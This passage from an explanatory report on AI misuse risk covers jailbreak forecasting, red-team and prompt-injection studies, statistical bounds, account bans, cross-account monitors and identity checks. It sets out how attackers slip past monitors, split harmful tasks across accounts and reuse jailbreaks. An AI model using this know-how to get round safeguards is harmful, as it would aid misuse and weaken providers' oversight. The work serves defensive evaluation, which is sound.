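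To illustrate the line with invented numbers, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10^−6), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase removes a third of what remains. The worst of 10,000 queries would have an elicitation probability of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would very probably have found nothing.

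The researchers tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The researchers used as few as 100 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −ln p is log-normal. This baseline extrapolates from typical queries instead of extreme ones.

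The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| What the forecast predicts | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 1.7 (about 50-fold) | 2.4 (about 250-fold) |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 (about 6-fold) | 3.7 (about 4,500-fold) |
| Chance of at least one specified output, forecast from 1,000 queries | 1.3 (about 20-fold) | 2.5 (about 330-fold) |

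The average error was 50-fold, but the errors varied widely. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low make the risk look smaller than it is. This happened with 34% of the new method's forecasts and 72% of the baseline's.

Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one exact sentence or a keyword within it. This takes much less computation than measuring the chance of a useful answer, but the chance is also much smaller. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted those that contained the keyword. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for the assumption that no query would ever be worse than the worst one in the test.

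This study resamples queries that all come from the same source. The closest human equivalent is either many strangers who each try once, with similar ideas about what to ask, or one person running a script without reading the answers, since the formula for aggregate risk is the same for both. The study doesn't model a person who adapts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model, which would break the assumption that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution.

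One part of the paper does compare volume with skill, by imagining a tester with a fixed budget who could buy many queries from a cheap model or 10 to 100 times fewer from a better one. In one example, ten times as many queries from the cheaper model produced the more dangerous worst query. The forecasts were right about which option was better in 63% of 223 such comparisons, while always picking the option that was more often better would have been right in 54%. The forecasts' accuracy was 79% when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

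### Counting effort instead of attempts

A thousand attempts may take an attacker a few seconds or several months. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore plot success against computing effort instead of the number of queries. They count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those for running the target model and judging its answers. Their main measure is the average effort at which half of the harmful requests have succeeded.

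They ran three automated attacks, with up to ten queries per request, on ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models were harder to break, but mainly for the attack that used the most computation. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the computation this attack needed rose 20-fold, from 20 to 400 trillion operations. The attack that used the least computation needed only 2.8 times as much, and its success rate within ten queries fell only from 99% to 94%. An attacker who can choose will use the attack that needs the least computation, so the 20-fold increase for the other gives little protection.

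The effort needed for a successful attack also varied about fivefold between categories of harm on a single model, so a model's average resistance may be a poor measure of its resistance to the kind of request a persistent user cares about. In the Tulu 3 family, a later stage of general training undid some of the protection from an earlier one, and the success rate of the attack that took the least effort rose from 50% to 90%.

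In absolute terms, all of these attacks need very little computing power. The most demanding one took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor to work through 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. For a person, the main obstacles are more likely to be time, the need for new accounts and the risk of getting caught, none of which the measure includes.

This design is somewhat closer than the others to how an adaptive person behaves, because one of the attacks adjusts each query to the previous answer. But ten queries are too few to show what happens when someone keeps trying for weeks, and the attack starts from scratch on every request, whereas a person would use what they had learned from earlier ones.

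### Tests with people

*Risk Under Pressure* and the resampling studies leave open whether the per-query rate predicts how often a persistent human succeeds. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a paper about training OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow its developer's instructions, has data for a rough check. The researchers hired 127 remote workers in the United States to make the model break rules, such as keeping a PIN secret, and asked them to refine their attempts as they went. Each worker took on ten tasks. Each task had a prize pool of $30 per assigned worker, split among those who succeeded. Most tasks had 17 workers, so a sole winner usually earned $510. This rewarded persistence on hard tasks and discouraged workers from sharing what they had found.

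The last column of the table applies 1 − (1 − p)^n to the paper's averages, as if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Version of the model | Average attempts per worker and task | Success per attempt | Success per worker and task | Expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% | 39% |
| With extra training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% | 19% |
| With extra training and a monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% | 8% |

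The formula gives a reasonable first guess, but it is too high every time. Only the middle row shows a clear gap, because rounding alone could put the expected figure in the bottom row anywhere between 6% and 10%. Fixed differences between workers or tasks would produce a gap in this direction, but so would differences in how many attempts people made, and the two can't be separated using the averages.

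The table also shows that people respond to a stronger safeguard by making more attempts. The extra training reduced success per attempt by about three-quarters, but success per worker and task by only about two-thirds, because workers tried 60% more times. An experiment that resamples a fixed number of outputs cannot detect this increase in attempts.

A much larger data set comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 464 people tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in the emails, web pages and code that the agents read. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Hijacking an agent is different from asking a model for something harmful, and prize money attracts different people than crime does. But this is one of the few cases with public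 data on how attempts were spread across people.

The 50 most active participants, 11% of the total, made about 88% of the attempts. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else. A Pareto distribution with this share would have an α of about 1.06, a heavier tail than the 80/20 rule implies.

The heaviest users' successes seem to reflect volume more than skill, although the paper suggests that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The 50 people with the most attempts made 88% of all attempts. They had at most about 88% of the successes, because that was the share of the 50 people with the most successes. Their success rate per attempt was therefore no higher than average, and the covariance between volume and skill was about zero or negative. This comparison could understate their skill if they chose the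 hardest targets, which is possible because success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

There was also little sign that participants as a whole improved. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. Several models had a steeper stretch between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues think that someone may have found an approach that worked and then reused it. One participant certainly reused an approach, since 63 of the successes that the organisers collected into a benchmark were nearly identical and came from that person. Those 63 successes covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Counting them as independent would overstate the evidence, because they all depend on one person's discovery.

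### When a few testers make all the attempts

The same problem affects a test in which nobody succeeds. Suppose a developer reports 10,000 attempts and no successes. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. The highest p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 0.03%, which is the 95% upper bound on p. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts this bound at about 3/n after n attempts with no successes, because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3.

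Suppose 20 testers made those attempts, 500 each. The sample size for estimating how many people could succeed is then 20. The 95% upper bound on the share of such people who would succeed within 500 attempts is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. So the same test is compatible with a per-query success rate of 0.03% and with one person in seven succeeding within 500 attempts.

These two bounds are consistent, since someone who makes 500 independent attempts with a 0.03% chance each has a 14% chance of at least one success. But they imply different limits for people who persist longer than the testers did. If attempts are independent, the chance of success for someone who makes 5,000 could be as high as 78%. If instead each person either has the necessary skill or doesn't, extra attempts add nothing and the bound stays at 14%.

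Most cases lie somewhere in between, and the design effect measures where. Survey statisticians use it for samples that come in clusters, such as several people from each household. If each tester makes m attempts, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same tester, the variance of the measured success rate is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent attempts. The formula follows from adding up the variances. Each attempt contributes its own variance, plus a share ρ of that variance for each of the m − 1 other attempts by the same tester. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

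With m = 500, even a very small correlation matters. The table shows the bounds on the per-query rate implied by 10,000 attempts without a success. The bound in the last column is calculated directly from the probability that all 20 testers fail, assuming their chances of success follow a Beta distribution with the same ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound from the rule of three | Bound from the Beta distribution |
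|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 6 | 1,669 | 0.18% | 0.08% |
| 0.05 | 26 | 385 | 0.8% | 0.24% |
| 0.1 | 51 | 196 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 500 | 20 | 15% | 14% |

For the earlier Beta(0.1, 9.9) population, ρ is 1/(0.1 + 9.9 + 1), or about 0.09. At that correlation, the true per-query rate could be more than ten times the upper limit given by the simple rule of three. The two right-hand columns differ because the design effect describes variance, much of which comes from the occasional tester who succeeds repeatedly. A result of zero depends only on whether anyone succeeds, so combining the design effect with the rule of three is too cautious. A test with no successes can't be used to estimate ρ, so the estimate has to come from another test.

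When there are successes, the design effect widens the margin of error. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence against planted instructions, employed seven expert testers for 144 hours in total. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 (13.3%) worked against at least one model. The margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points either way if the attacks were independent, but about 8 points if the testers submitted equal numbers and ρ was 0.1. Seven people are too few to estimate ρ precisely, but publishing each tester's attempts and successes would at least show whether one or two of them made most of the 386 successful attacks.

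Adding testers lowers the upper bound on the share of people who could succeed far more than adding attempts by the same testers. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tests classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the researchers invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak. If nobody succeeds in a test with 405 active testers, the bound is about 0.7%, compared with 14% for 20 testers. If half of those invited never start, it is 1.5%. The bound also applies only to people who put in a similar amount of effort. The researchers estimated the total at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, or about 12 hours for each person invited, while a serious actor could spend months.

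The number of attempts can depend on which users are included. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up, counts only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, in order to exclude people who were using their free access for something else. That is reasonable, but a tester who was good at avoiding detection could fall below 5% and be excluded too.

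Finally, testers are never a random sample of the people who would misuse a model, but all of these bounds treat them as one. *Constitutional Classifiers* chose its 405 testers from 800 applicants partly for their experience, which probably makes them better at getting past safeguards than most people who would misuse a model. It also chose them for their available time and "demonstrated ethical judgment".

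## Account bans and cross-account monitoring: the arithmetic and the tests

The formulas so far set no limit on how many times someone can try. In practice, a provider that notices a harmful attempt can close the account, so the number of attempts someone gets depends on how quickly the provider notices. People who need many attempts also give the provider many chances to catch them. A monitor that misses almost all individual attempts may therefore stop almost every persistent user, as long as the ban keeps them out.

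Redwood Research based a plan against bioterrorism on this idea. The developer would keep biology data out of its main model and offer a second model with that knowledge through a separate, more expensive interface that requires identity checks. Several AI monitors would score every query there. To make it hard to fool all the monitors at once, the developer would train them on different data and show some only the question or only the answer. Human experts would then read the most suspicious queries. The developer would permanently ban anyone the experts found seeking a biological weapon or trying to jailbreak the model, and report would-be bioterrorists to the FBI.

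### One flag in a hundred queries

Suppose the experts have time to read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries. Suppose also that a biological weapon takes 100 harmful queries, and that the attacker is competent enough that the system has only a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance of getting all 100 past the system is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the developer has a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker first.

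A 5% detection probability is harder to achieve than it sounds, because it is fifty times what the experts would get by picking 0.1% of queries at random. With random picks, they would catch this attacker only 9.5% of the time.

The table shows how the result depends on the number of queries an attacker needs.

| Harmful queries needed | Caught first, at 2.5% detection | Caught first, at 5% | Caught first, at 10% |
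|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 22% | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 53% | 79% | 96% |
| 50 | 72% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 92% | 99.4% | 99.997% |

If ten very good answers are enough, as they might be on the rival view described earlier, the same monitors catch the attacker only 40% of the time. To get back to 99.4%, they would need a 40% chance of detecting each query. So the argument depends at least as much on how much help an attacker needs to make a biological weapon as on how good the monitors are.

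Redwood Research would test the system by asking several teams of biologists and AI experts to get about 50 varied bioterrorism queries past it. The teams would know roughly how the safeguards work and could practise on a copy built from open models. If each query has a 5% chance of being detected, the developer should catch such a team 92% of the time.

The essay considers the objection that more than 200 people might try. If 200 independent actors each have a 0.6% chance of finishing, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will. Redwood Research replies that the developer should change its rules once cases appear. For example, if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the developer's models, the developer must shut down the interface or make the monitoring much more reliable.

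This reply is stronger than it may look, because the actors the developer catches warn it about those it hasn't caught yet. If the 200 actors come one after another, the developer will usually catch all of the first four, and the chance that any of those four finishes is only about 2%. If they all start on the same day, the system will catch about ten of them on their first query.

The reply depends on fast review. Someone who sends 100 queries in an afternoon will finish long before a review that takes a week. The flag may still help the police, but the model will already have helped the user. Redwood Research suggests pausing users who have many queries waiting for review, which partly solves this problem.

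### Attackers whom the monitors never catch

So far, every attacker has had the same 5% chance of detection per query. Suppose instead that 2% of attackers always evade the monitors. A randomly chosen attacker then has a 2.6% chance of finishing instead of 0.6%, and more than three-quarters of those who finish come from the undetectable 2%. Doubling the detection probability for everyone else, to 10%, would reduce the overall chance only from 2.6% to 2.0%. The rule about open investigations can still stop the undetectable attackers, but only if detectable ones trigger it first.

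Milder differences between attackers matter too. Suppose the detection probability varies between them according to a Beta(1, 19) distribution, which has an average of 5%. The chance that an attacker gets through 100 queries undetected is then 19/119, or 16%, which is 27 times as high as when everyone has exactly 5%. The reason is the same as for the long runs of failures discussed earlier, but here it favours the attacker. An average detection rate from a test with a few teams therefore can't support a figure like 99.4%. The developer would also need to know how much the rate varied between teams.

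### Why cybercrime is different

For cybercrime, the same essay accepts much weaker monitoring. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already work as paid hackers, so a model that isn't far better than them mainly makes their labour cheaper. No single success is then a catastrophe, and the damage grows with the total help that criminals get.

Halving the detection rate can raise a single attacker's chance of finishing by much more than it raises total damage. At 5% detection, an account gets an average of 19 harmful queries past the monitors before a ban, so reaching the 100,000 queries that Redwood Research associates with $100 million of damage would take more than 5,000 accounts. At 2.5% detection, it would take about half as many accounts, so the damage per account would roughly double. For the bioterrorist who needs 100 queries, the same fall in detection raises the chance of finishing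 about thirteenfold, from 0.6% to 8%.

This is why the essay suggests that experts might read only 0.01% of queries for cybercrime. The developer would also be monitoring its main model, where reviews have to be cheap and a passport check may be impractical. As a fallback, the essay proposes estimating the total number of cybercrime queries and the likely damage, then starting to require identification if the damage passes some threshold.

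Language models now do more than make hacking cheaper. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that they can find thousands of severe software vulnerabilities. If one successful session can produce a serious attack, then the total number of queries is a poor guide to the damage from some cybercrime, as it is for biological weapons.

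### The race between success and the ban

In the bioterrorism example, every query that escapes detection helps the attacker. But if the model refuses most harmful requests, most attempts give the attacker nothing and can still lead to a ban.

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that it leads to a ban, and suppose the two are independent. Let P be the chance that an account gets at least one success before its ban. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails without a ban, and the account is back where it started. So

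P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

and solving for P gives

P = p/(p + d − pd)

When p and d are small, pd is negligible, and P is about p/(p + d). The formula counts a success even if the same attempt triggers the ban, because the user has already received the harmful answer.

With p = 0.1% and d = 5%, the chance is about 2%, compared with the earlier 63% for a thousand attempts without bans. Further attempts on the same account don't raise it. Because only the ratio of p to d matters, halving the model's failure rate lowers the chance about as much as doubling the detection probability.

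Suppose the same person can open 50 new accounts, one after another. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 63%. This matches the figure for a thousand attempts without bans because 50 accounts that last about 20 attempts each allow roughly a thousand attempts. If new accounts are free, bans don't reduce an attacker's chance of eventual success. They only raise the number of accounts needed, to about 1 + d/p on average, or 51 here. At $20 per account, that costs about $1,000. Getting that many accounts is much harder if each one requires a different person's passport.

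Redwood Research's 99.4% figure relies on identity checks in the same way. A hundred queries at 5% detection produce five flags on average, so someone who could replace each banned account and keep the answers would need about six accounts to finish all hundred. The essay therefore proposes also banning close associates of a banned person, at least temporarily, and looking for connections to banned people in later identity checks.

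Imperfect identity checks can still be very useful. If a ban keeps the person out with probability k, and otherwise they return and keep trying, the formula for their chance of success becomes p/(p + kd). That chance is 2% when every ban holds, 4% when half of them hold, and 17% when only one in ten does. Halving the reliability of the identity check therefore has the same effect as halving the detection probability.

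A delay in banning can do more harm than either. If an attacker with the same p and d makes another 200 attempts between the flag and the ban, the chance of success on one account rises from 2% to about 20%.

Under this formula, bans protect against people who have to search for a way past the safeguards, because they fail many times first and each failure may expose them. But someone who arrives with a jailbreak that works half the time has about a 95% chance of getting an answer before being banned. A ban can only limit how many answers that person gets, so the calculation again depends on how many answers the harm requires.

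### Flags on harmless users

False flags also add up. In the first section's example, a 0.1% false positive rate gave a harmless user with a thousand queries a 63% chance of at least one false flag. A provider that banned people after a single automatic flag would lose most of its busiest customers.

Redwood Research avoids this by sending flagged queries to human readers instead of directly banning the account. The readers then have to find a few harmful queries among many harmless ones. Suppose an interface handles a million queries a day and experts read 1,000 flagged ones. If an attacker sends 100 queries that day, about five of the 1,000 will be real attacks.

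A provider could instead wait for several flags before acting. The table shows how this would affect a harmless user who sends 1,000 queries and an attacker who sends 100 harmful ones, with the same error rates as before.

| Flags needed before action | Harmless user reaches that number | Attacker reaches it within 100 queries | Attacker's average queries before action, if there is no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
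| 1 | 63% | 99.4% | 20 |
| 2 | 26% | 96% | 40 |
| 3 | 8% | 88% | 60 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 56% | 100 |

Requiring three flags reduces the share of harmless users affected from 63% to about 8%, but it raises the share of attackers who finish from 0.6% to 12%. That may be a good trade for spam, but it probably isn't for biological weapons, where the provider would do better to pay for more readers.

If flags never expire, the rule protects harmless users less as they send more queries. After 3,000 queries, a harmless user has a 58% chance of having three flags. So the rule needs a time limit, or it should count flags in proportion to queries. But a time limit also helps an attacker patient enough to spread 100 queries over a year.

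All of these figures assume that false flags are spread randomly among harmless users, which is surely wrong, because a virologist's ordinary work looks more suspicious than a cookery writer's. Requiring several flags protects people who are occasionally flagged by chance, but it doesn't protect people whose work resembles misuse. If the monitor flags 2% of a virologist's queries, a thousand queries will produce about 20 flags, enough to trigger either a three-flag or a five-flag rule.

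### Monitoring across accounts

Providers can make fresh accounts less useful by monitoring several accounts together. Most monitors check one conversation at a time. "Stateful" defences also take earlier queries into account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes the simple version, in which the provider records each user's queries under a stable identifier and blocks the user once there is enough evidence of misuse. This version fails when someone splits a harmful task between accounts so that each conversation looks ordinary.

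Brown and colleagues built a monitor for such cases. It processes each request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the conversation into a list of numbers (an embedding), arranged so that conversations about similar things get similar numbers.
3. The system compares this list with the centres of existing clusters of conversations, from any account. It adds the conversation to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if nothing is close enough.
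4. If the request is suspicious in itself, or if its cluster has collected enough suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The computationally intensive fourth step also runs rarely, so response times hardly changed for about 99% of traffic.

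To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless transcripts of coding and web-browsing agents. They used either 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

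| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With 100 times as much harmless traffic and a more sensitive setting, the new monitor caught 85.0% of attacks at a false positive rate of 4.30%. The standard monitor had to interrupt 9.01% of harmless conversations to catch as many. The new monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier, after 25 harmful steps instead of 37 on Brown and colleagues' measure. Earlier detection could matter more than the extra attacks caught, because the later steps of a cyberattack cause most of the damage.

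Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this directly because its rows use different false positive rates. With more harmless conversations, more happen to resemble the attack, and these fill the clusters with irrelevant evidence. A large provider could easily have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so the results may be optimistic for real traffic. But the monitor used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, and a newer one might judge the clusters better.

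The false positive rates are also too high for automatic bans. One of the test runs included 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would interrupt about 400 of the harmless ones. A harmless user with 20 conversations would have about a 26% chance of at least one interruption. This may be tolerable if an interruption means one refused request, but not if it means losing the account.

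For two months, six testers who could see the monitor's scores and clusters tried to defeat it, making more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. The weaknesses they found led to improvements in the design. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because testers reused variations of the same attack after switching accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

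The calculation with 50 fresh accounts gave each one the same 5% detection probability per attempt. If earlier accounts leave traces, d rises with each new account. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each new account until it reaches 50%. The chance of success across the 50 accounts then falls from 63% to about 13%. Six testers are too few to show how large the effect would be for attackers in general, but this finding is a reason to think that persistence can work against an attacker even when banned users can open new accounts.

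Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They consider a provider that cannot tell which accounts belong to the same person, while harmless users ask for the same pieces of help as the attacker. They prove that if nothing about the accounts distinguishes the attacker's from those of harmless users, the provider can block more attacks only by refusing more harmless users.

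They also tested ten policies, including no monitoring and an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' design. Each policy was allowed to refuse at most 1% of the harmless requests that resembled parts of an attack, and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. A monitor given exact information about what each request could contribute to a harmful task could stop every attack only by refusing about 22% of the similar harmless requests. A monitor also given information about which accounts were pooling their answers stopped every attack without refusing any harmless request.

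So the missing information was about who was asking. Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs either reliable links between accounts or a way to make new identities and repeated attempts difficult or expensive.

The two studies differ mainly in their harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues used ordinary coding and browsing, most of which doesn't look much like an attack, while Sun and colleagues deliberately generated harmless requests for the same capabilities. Real traffic is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't say where without knowing how many harmless users make similar requests. Both studies also used simulated attacks, so they show what the monitors can do under stated conditions, not how often they would catch real criminals.

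### Flags on requests that the model refuses

A monitor can also flag someone whose request the model would have refused anyway. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested how often this happens in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They assembled about 6,200 AI agent transcripts and ran 17 monitor configurations on them. In some transcripts, a user has split a harmful task into steps. In others, the user is the victim of malicious instructions hidden in outside material.

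On the split tasks, most monitors did well by the usual measure, catching 78% to 96% of harmful transcripts when allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless ones. Pramod and colleagues then checked whether the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful task. It did in only 14% to 50% of harmful transcripts, and nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. Many early flags fell on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found one that came before anything harmful had appeared.

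To study refusals, Pramod and colleagues made 1,644 altered copies of harmful transcripts, each identical to the original up to the point where the agent refuses. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions flagged 28% to 48% of the copies with most underlying models, compared with the 10% allowed for harmless transcripts. The researchers count these flags as errors and warn that monitors of this kind, in real use, would interrupt users or send them for human review over requests the agent had refused.

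Whether flags on refused requests are errors depends on what the provider does with them. They achieve nothing if the purpose is to stop a harmful action, but a system of bans depends on them. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker fails about 999 times for every success. If the monitor ignored refused requests, the attacker could keep trying until one worked, and the chance of eventually succeeding would rise from the 2% in the earlier formula to almost 100%.

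The warning still applies, because models also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. A user may lose an account for asking a legitimate question that the model refused. A provider could reduce this risk by treating a refused request as weaker evidence than a harmful request that the model answered, or by requiring a human to read the exchange before any ban.

The benchmark has limits. A single model, Gemma 4, wrote all of the agents' responses and simulated the tools for the split tasks, and other language models marked where the harm began. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a good score is not evidence that the monitor would catch someone trying to avoid it.

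Neither their results nor those of Brown and colleagues show whether Redwood Research's 5% catch rate for harmful queries is realistic. The monitors that caught 90% of harmful transcripts were allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless ones. At a 10% rate, a harmless user with 20 conversations would have an 88% chance of being flagged at least once. Redwood Research allows its monitors to flag only 0.1% of queries, and a monitor's performance at one threshold is a poor guide to its performance at a much stricter one.

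### Identity checks and verified access

Providers have begun to check identities in some cases. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks for a physical government-issued photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, when people use certain capabilities or when its routine integrity checks require it. An outside firm, Persona, verifies the identities. Anthropic does not accept photocopies or digital IDs, which makes it harder to use one document for many accounts.

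The checks can also help people whom a monitor has wrongly flagged. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a company spokesperson said the policy that took effect in July applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. These users could appeal with identification instead of losing their accounts outright. For a virologist with 20 false flags, proof of identity and occupation may help more than any change to the threshold.

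Verified access applies this idea before anyone gets flagged. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the same question about viral surface proteins may come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and that the text alone isn't enough to tell which. In the proposed system, a classifier sorts the model's answers into risk categories, and the system checks whether the user has the credentials for the answer's category. Everyday questions would need no credentials. Advanced biological engineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require confirmation from an institution such as a university. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from any user.

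OpenAI has adopted a version of this for hacking. Its November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, introduces a model trained to find exploitable software flaws and develop fixes. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers can use it at first, because of concern that it could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands.

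Restricting access lets experts read a larger share of the queries. Suppose again that they can read 1,000 a day. If the public sends a million, they can read 0.1% of them. If only approved users can reach the dangerous capability and they send 20,000, the same experts can read 5%. Even picking queries at random, they would achieve the 5% detection probability that Redwood Research needs, provided they recognised the harmful ones they read. A monitor that selected queries better than chance would raise that probability.

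The gain depends on approved users being who they claim to be and keeping control of their accounts. An attacker with a genuine university post would pass the check but would still be monitored, and could lose both the account and a credential that is harder to replace than an email address. Wybitul acknowledges other drawbacks, including less privacy, unequal access and extra friction when the classifier puts a harmless answer in a restricted category. A researcher without an institution could lose access to answers that a student at a large university gets.

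Checking customers is also harder for everyday use of a model than for the large computing contracts that regulators first had in mind. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the companies that rent computers to train models are few and easy to identify, while people using a finished model send enormous numbers of small requests, often through software. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. These 15 are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability.

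Redwood Research notes that none of these measures works on a model people can download and run themselves. There is no account to ban and nobody monitors the queries, so d is zero and p/(p + d) becomes 100% for anyone who has some chance of success and keeps trying long enough.

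## Developers' threat reports and ban counts

Most of the calculations so far have used invented figures for how many harmful attempts each person makes, because only developers have the real ones. Developers could publish them most simply as a concentration curve, which graphs the share of all harmful attempts made by the most active 0.1% of users, the most active 1% and so on, but no AI developer has published one. Developers do publish reports on actors they have caught, and Anthropic also counts the accounts it bans. Both contain some evidence about concentration, but both are easy to overinterpret.

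### A year of accounts banned for hacking

The largest set of cases comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the summary against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics (goals such as stealing data) and techniques (ways of reaching those goals). The accounts produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

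Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, nearly always malware, and 65% to disguise files or code. Far fewer used it after breaking in. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

The median account used 16 techniques, and the average was almost the same, at 16.7 (13,873 divided by 832). In the earlier Pareto example, the average was about four times the median, so the number of techniques per account does not look heavy-tailed.

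This tells us very little about how many attempts each account made, though. The low average suggests that the researchers counted each technique about once per account. If one person asks for a single malicious program and another asks for a thousand, each probably adds one observation under malware development. Counting this way leaves out the repeated requests that a concentration curve would show.

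### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the actor wanted, and the observed or potential impact. The inputs include Anthropic's safety classifiers and threat intelligence from inside and outside the company.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. The researchers chose addition to keep cases where one component is missing or unknown. One of their examples is an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit. The case deserves attention even though the user has no malicious intent. Another example is someone who builds working malware but has no known victim yet.

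Because the component scores are added, high scores on some components can offset a zero on another. Suppose each component runs from 0 to 10 (the real weights may differ). An account with scores of 0, 9 and 9 gets the same total as one with 6, 6 and 6, although multiplying the scores would give 0 and 216. Guru and colleagues accept this, and describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, not a prediction of whether an attack will succeed.

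The score also can't show a heavy tail in harm, because it stops at 100 and the average account already has 46.8. If eight accounts, about 1% of the sample, all scored 100, they would have only about 2% of the total score. The 54 accounts that used lateral movement make up 6.5% of the sample and averaged 56.4, which gives them 7.8% of the total. The worst intrusions could easily do thousands of times as much damage as the median one, and the score would hardly reflect it.

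The score is more useful as a ranking. Guru and colleagues found that the number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its score. The correlation was 0.27, which means a straight-line relationship would explain about 7% of the variation in scores. Technical skill, which is part of the score, had a similarly weak correlation of 0.28 with the rest of it, and leaving it out did not change the order of the top six accounts. Whether people used the chat interface, the programming interface or a coding agent also made no clear difference.

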